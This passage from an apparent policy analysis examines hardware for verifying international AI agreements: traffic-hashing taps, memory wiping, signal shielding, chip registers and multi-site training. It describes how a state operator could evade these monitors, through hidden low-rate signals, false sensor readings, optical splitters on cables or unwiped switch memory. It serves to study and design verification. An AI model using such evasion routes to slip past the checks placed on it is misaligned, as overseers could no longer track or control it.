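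| Monitoring of power and current | Laboratory demonstration on single chips | Tests on many chips at once |
| Inspector agents | Software demonstrations | Tests against a skilled state |
| Shielding of the building | Products made for other purposes | Cheap versions that factories can make in volume |

Taps are the most mature part of the system. Cankaya points out that about 100 American telecommunications providers use one company's equipment for lawful wiretaps, and that US rules in force until May 2026 required federal agencies with the most advanced logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. But in these cases a single authority decides what the equipment does, and nobody sells a tap for two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it.

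### Hashing traffic at full speed

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a test of whether ordinary hardware can hash everything on a fast link. One server sent traffic at up to 400 gigabits per second, and another, with a 32-core processor, hashed the payloads. The two fastest algorithms, SipHash and AES-GMAC, kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no algorithm kept up with the smallest packets, which were 64 bytes. The engineers also tried a network card with its own processor, which would have taken up less space, but it reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

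They also worked out how long each hash has to be. If there are N possible hashes, the expected number of packets before two share a hash by chance is

√(πN ÷ 2).

A 400-gigabit link can carry about 595 million of the smallest packets per second. At that rate, two different packets would first share a hash after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes, or about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes.

The choice of algorithm may be a problem for Cankaya's design. SipHash and AES-GMAC both mix a secret key into the calculation. Amodo Design sees a possible advantage in this, because only the verifier's equipment could then produce a valid hash. But in Cankaya's design, the operator must compute the same hashes to make sure that nothing else is leaving the building, so it would need the key too. Neither algorithm is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding two sets of data with the same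 hash. BLAKE3, which doesn't need a key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

Size is another obstacle, because this method needs roughly one server, two rack units high, for every link. Servers for 10,000 links would fill almost 480 standard racks, and Amodo Design doubts that this would be acceptable. Tapping only the outside link of each pod would be far easier. A data centre with 100,000 chips in pods of 256 has about 390 pods, so the servers would fill 19 racks if each pod had one such link.

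The outside links are also slower. Cankaya's cost estimate for these taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests. For a busy pod, that would be around 77 gigabits per second, less than a fifth of what Amodo Design tested. If that assumption is right, existing servers could probably handle a trial at the edges of pods. Nobody has published measurements that would confirm the assumption.

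Cankaya and Amodo Design both propose configurable chips (FPGAs) for permanent use. According to Cankaya's research note on taps, mid-range FPGAs can already run SHA-3, a standard cryptographic hash, at the speed of the fastest current links. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that does this, and Amodo Design has not yet built its own FPGA version.

A fast tap is useless if the operator can't later produce the exact data the tap hashed. Amodo Design calls this the most important open question, because a computer may divide the same answer into packets differently each time. The operator could store all the traffic or use networking software that always divides it the same way. Cankaya reports that such software has worked across several machines, in research that was still unpublished when the working paper appeared.

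The Secure Gateway Device, which would also remove hidden messages from the traffic, is further from use. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to be comparatively cheap. A treaty, however, would need a device that had already survived attacks by experts. Cankaya and colleagues also list basic questions that remain open, such as how to power the taps safely and how to make sure that, when the outputs of two of the processors differ, the device raises an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress.

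### Wiping memory in practice

Memory wiping has come further, though mostly on small machines. The verifier could send random data to fill a rack's memory and disks, but sending the 500 terabytes needed for a large rack would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. samdorey instead had the server generate the data from a short seed. Each value is a hash of its own position and some earlier values, so the server can't calculate it without first calculating those values.

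A dishonest operator might leave part of the memory unfilled and recalculate the missing values when asked. To prevent this, the method keeps only values that take a long time to recalculate. In the memory calculation, samdorey gave the server one millisecond to reply, enough time for about 40,900 hashes on the test processor, and chose values that needed at least 65,536. To find enough of these values, the server in one configuration had to calculate more than 2,000 for every one it kept, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections greatly reduced this time.

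On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the program erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and an entire attached disk. The 43-minute figure for a modern AI server without disks is an extrapolation from speeds measured on older Nvidia chips. The first published results left out part of the requirement to keep only values that are hard to recalculate, and samdorey had to correct them.

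The program can't erase the operating system it runs on. samdorey hopes to keep this remainder below one gigabyte, which is still enough to hold a model with 2 billion 4-bit weights. Every machine in the pod also has to be wiped at the same moment, or the operator could move the data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey has not yet found how to wipe it.

### Blocking radio and power-line signals

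The taps are useful only if the operator can't send data around them. Cankaya thinks holding hidden signals below about a thousand bits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At that rate, sending out a large model would take centuries, but sending a page of text would take 24 seconds. Cankaya would start with the channels that can carry the most data, using noise to drown out radio signals and filters to limit signals sent through power cables.

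Secure government buildings already use such filters, but manufacturers make few of them and assemble and test them mostly by hand. The filters are also designed to stop every leak, a stricter and more expensive standard than a treaty might require. The jamming equipment could use ordinary electronics, but Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration among the remaining work.

### How long the rest might take

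Cankaya's target of weeks or months is for installing existing equipment and doesn't include developing the missing parts. Harack and colleagues expect that development to take years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had verified and could use for confidential checks. Cankaya's auditing environment would do much the same job as that separate data centre, on a smaller scale.

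Nobody has built a complete prototype, so no outside team has tried to defeat one. The most recent tests cover single parts. In the November 2026 test of a current monitor, for example, Kimpson devised both the monitor and the five ways of evading it. An independent team would probably look for ways that Kimpson had not considered.

If states agreed to pause AI training today, they would have to manage without most of this equipment. David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), expects such a treaty would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. David describes the survey as the work of a non-expert, but the reasoning is sound, because satellites may be able to detect whether a large building is using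 power but not which model its chips are running.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them, and examine the equipment by hand. This could make a large unapproved training run very hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips and many people. Inspections would be less effective against a small run or an unapproved model answering questions. Inspectors from a rival state would also see much that the company wanted to keep secret, which hashes and sealed rooms are meant to prevent.

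### Coarse warnings or complete records

Many parts are still missing, which has led to a dispute over what to build first. Cankaya wants evidence of every forward pass, because totals can't show whether an operator is following rules on approved models or prohibited uses. One commenter on the working paper thought this was a good medium- or long-term goal but too ambitious for now, and wanted defences that states could deploy cheaply and widely.

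The commenter gave the example of software that sorts work into three categories: training, inference and "potentially training". It would use data that cloud providers already collect to run their machines, so it would need little new equipment. A "potentially training" result would prompt an inspection, even without proof. The commenter urged haste because companies and states have repeated incentives to race and know little about one another's abilities and intentions. Baker and colleagues treat such classification as a supplement to stronger evidence, whereas the commenter would base an early-warning system on it.

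A coarse system is cheap because it relies on the operator's own data, which is also its main weakness. In Cankaya's worst case, the state controls the cloud provider and can have it report false readings. Sensors outside the chip, like Kimpson's current probe, would be harder to deceive, but trustworthy people would have to be on site to install and guard them and to supervise the recordings used to train the monitor.

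Verification also needs enough inspectors to check false alarms. If the software wrongly labelled 1% of pods as "potentially training" each day, a data centre with 390 pods would need about four inspections a day. Even if the software classified every pod correctly, it would detect only training on pods declared for inference, not unapproved models serving customers.

The right order therefore depends on the agreement. A temporary ban on large training runs could begin with coarse monitoring and inspectors, since the violation is large and the alternative may be to switch the machines off. An approved-model list needs records detailed enough for replay. States that expect to want such a list later have a reason to install taps early, because nobody can create a commitment retroactively, and without one the verifier has no independent record of earlier work. If a tap starts hashing in January,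 an auditing environment finished in December can still examine January's work, provided the operator has kept the data.

Researchers also disagree about how much to focus on inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in first proving that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models. The AI 2040 plan, for example, would verify inference first and training later. Such proof could support a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder but would allow some training to continue.

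Lui warns against making inference-only verification the only serious technical and political bet, without calling it useless. The warning has some force, because the tools that are ready will limit what diplomats can offer. If those tools can verify only a complete pause, a state that would accept slower training but not a pause would have no agreement to sign. Cankaya would still start by verifying inference, and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Such audits can miss hidden abilities, so this plan would leave a gap in verification for as long as developers kept training.

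### Chips the system never sees

The equipment covers only the data centres where states install it, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from their design. Another commenter objected that Cankaya's wider system therefore fails if a government and its companies can build a data centre without the verifier knowing, and that the states would need at least a chip-tracking system they both trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but thought its solutions were more political than technical.

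The tracking would have to be very accurate. In Gloria Z's example, 100 hidden chips were enough to reach the stricter training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty within four months. Those chips would fit in 13 eight-chip servers. If a state had a million such chips, its register would have to account for all but one in 10,000 to rule out a secret project of this size.

Inspectors could account for new chips by counting them as they leave the factory, if they had access to every factory, including those in the rival state. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find, since owners may have resold, moved or scrapped them. A state could also report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site, so inspectors would need to witness the destruction of chips reported as broken. These steps require access to factories, warehouses and company records, which supports Cankaya's view that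 the main difficulty is political.

Tracking and taps also depend on each other. A perfect register would show where the chips are but not what they do. Taps show what the declared chips sent out, but they protect much less if an operator can take a model from a monitored site and run it elsewhere.

### Training across several sites

Taps work best when little has to cross the boundary they monitor. Training one model across two data centres breaks that condition, because the sites must keep exchanging updates.

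If they exchanged a one-terabyte update every ten seconds, the connection would have to carry 800 gigabits per second, twice the speed in Amodo Design's test. It could also carry a secret one-terabyte model out of the building in ten seconds, so the verifier could no longer rely on the connection being too slow for that. The verifier would have to confirm that the updates came from declared training, which is much harder to replay than inference. Storing the updates would take about 8.6 petabytes a day.

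One commenter suggested allowing such training only between monitored sites, and requiring the hashes of the data leaving one site to match the hashes of the data arriving at the other. Matching hashes would show that nobody had changed the data on the way, but an operator could still attach its own optical splitter to the cable and send a copy to a hidden site. Encryption would not help the verifier, because the operator would hold the keys. Inspectors would have to guard the whole route, which might be hundreds of kilometres long.

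Moving a finished model to another data centre creates a similar risk, but it happens rarely and inspectors could supervise it. For continuous training, Cankaya suggests attaching splitters to many fibres and sampling them at random, so the operator can't predict which fibre the verifier will examine or when. This would reduce the cost of recording, but it would not stop someone copying the data in transit.

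Cankaya expects training across several sites to be rare because the next generation of data centres will probably be large enough to train a model at one site. If that forecast is wrong, an agreement could forbid training across sites. That rule would be easier to check but would favour the state with the largest single data centre.

### What governments have said and done

No government appears to have publicly asked or agreed to have a rival inspect its data centres with this kind of equipment, and none appears to have announced funding for a complete system. The closest precedents are much narrower. Singapore's AI safety institute, for example, took part in the double-blind test of Google's model, but Google volunteered and the test involved no rival state.

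Vice President JD Vance has described the problem that verification is meant to solve. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his response when asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He did not know, partly because of the question "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" A reliable way to check whether China had paused would remove that reason for refusing. It might still not produce an agreement, because a state that thinks it is winning may not want both sides to slow down equally.

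Policy groups have pressed the US and Chinese governments to talk. Before a meeting between the two countries planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to start slowing frontier development so that methods of controlling AI could catch up. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that both countries would gain from sharing advances in testing and safety. It noted that China already requires companies to register and test models, so Chinese officials have practical experience of checking AI. But that experience comes from regulating their own companies, and it gives them no reason to let foreign inspectors in.

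The most direct study of an agreement between the two countries comes from outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, considers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars, which suggests that experts on both sides can discuss the subject in common terms, though the paper does not commit either state. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

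Britain has made the most specific recent diplomatic proposal. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a compact that would include independent checks. These could be anything from outside tests of a model to taps in a data centre, and a state could support the tests but refuse the taps.

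States would probably find some parts of Cankaya's system easier to accept than others. A tap at the edge of a commercial pod sends out only hashes, which the operator can check, and it resembles equipment that governments already use. The auditing environment would be much harder to accept, because a rival's computers would process secret weights inside the operator's building. Military data centres would be harder still. An agreement would therefore have the best chance if it began with taps on civilian inference, but the verifier could not check the hashes until the states also agreed on a way to open and replay the records.
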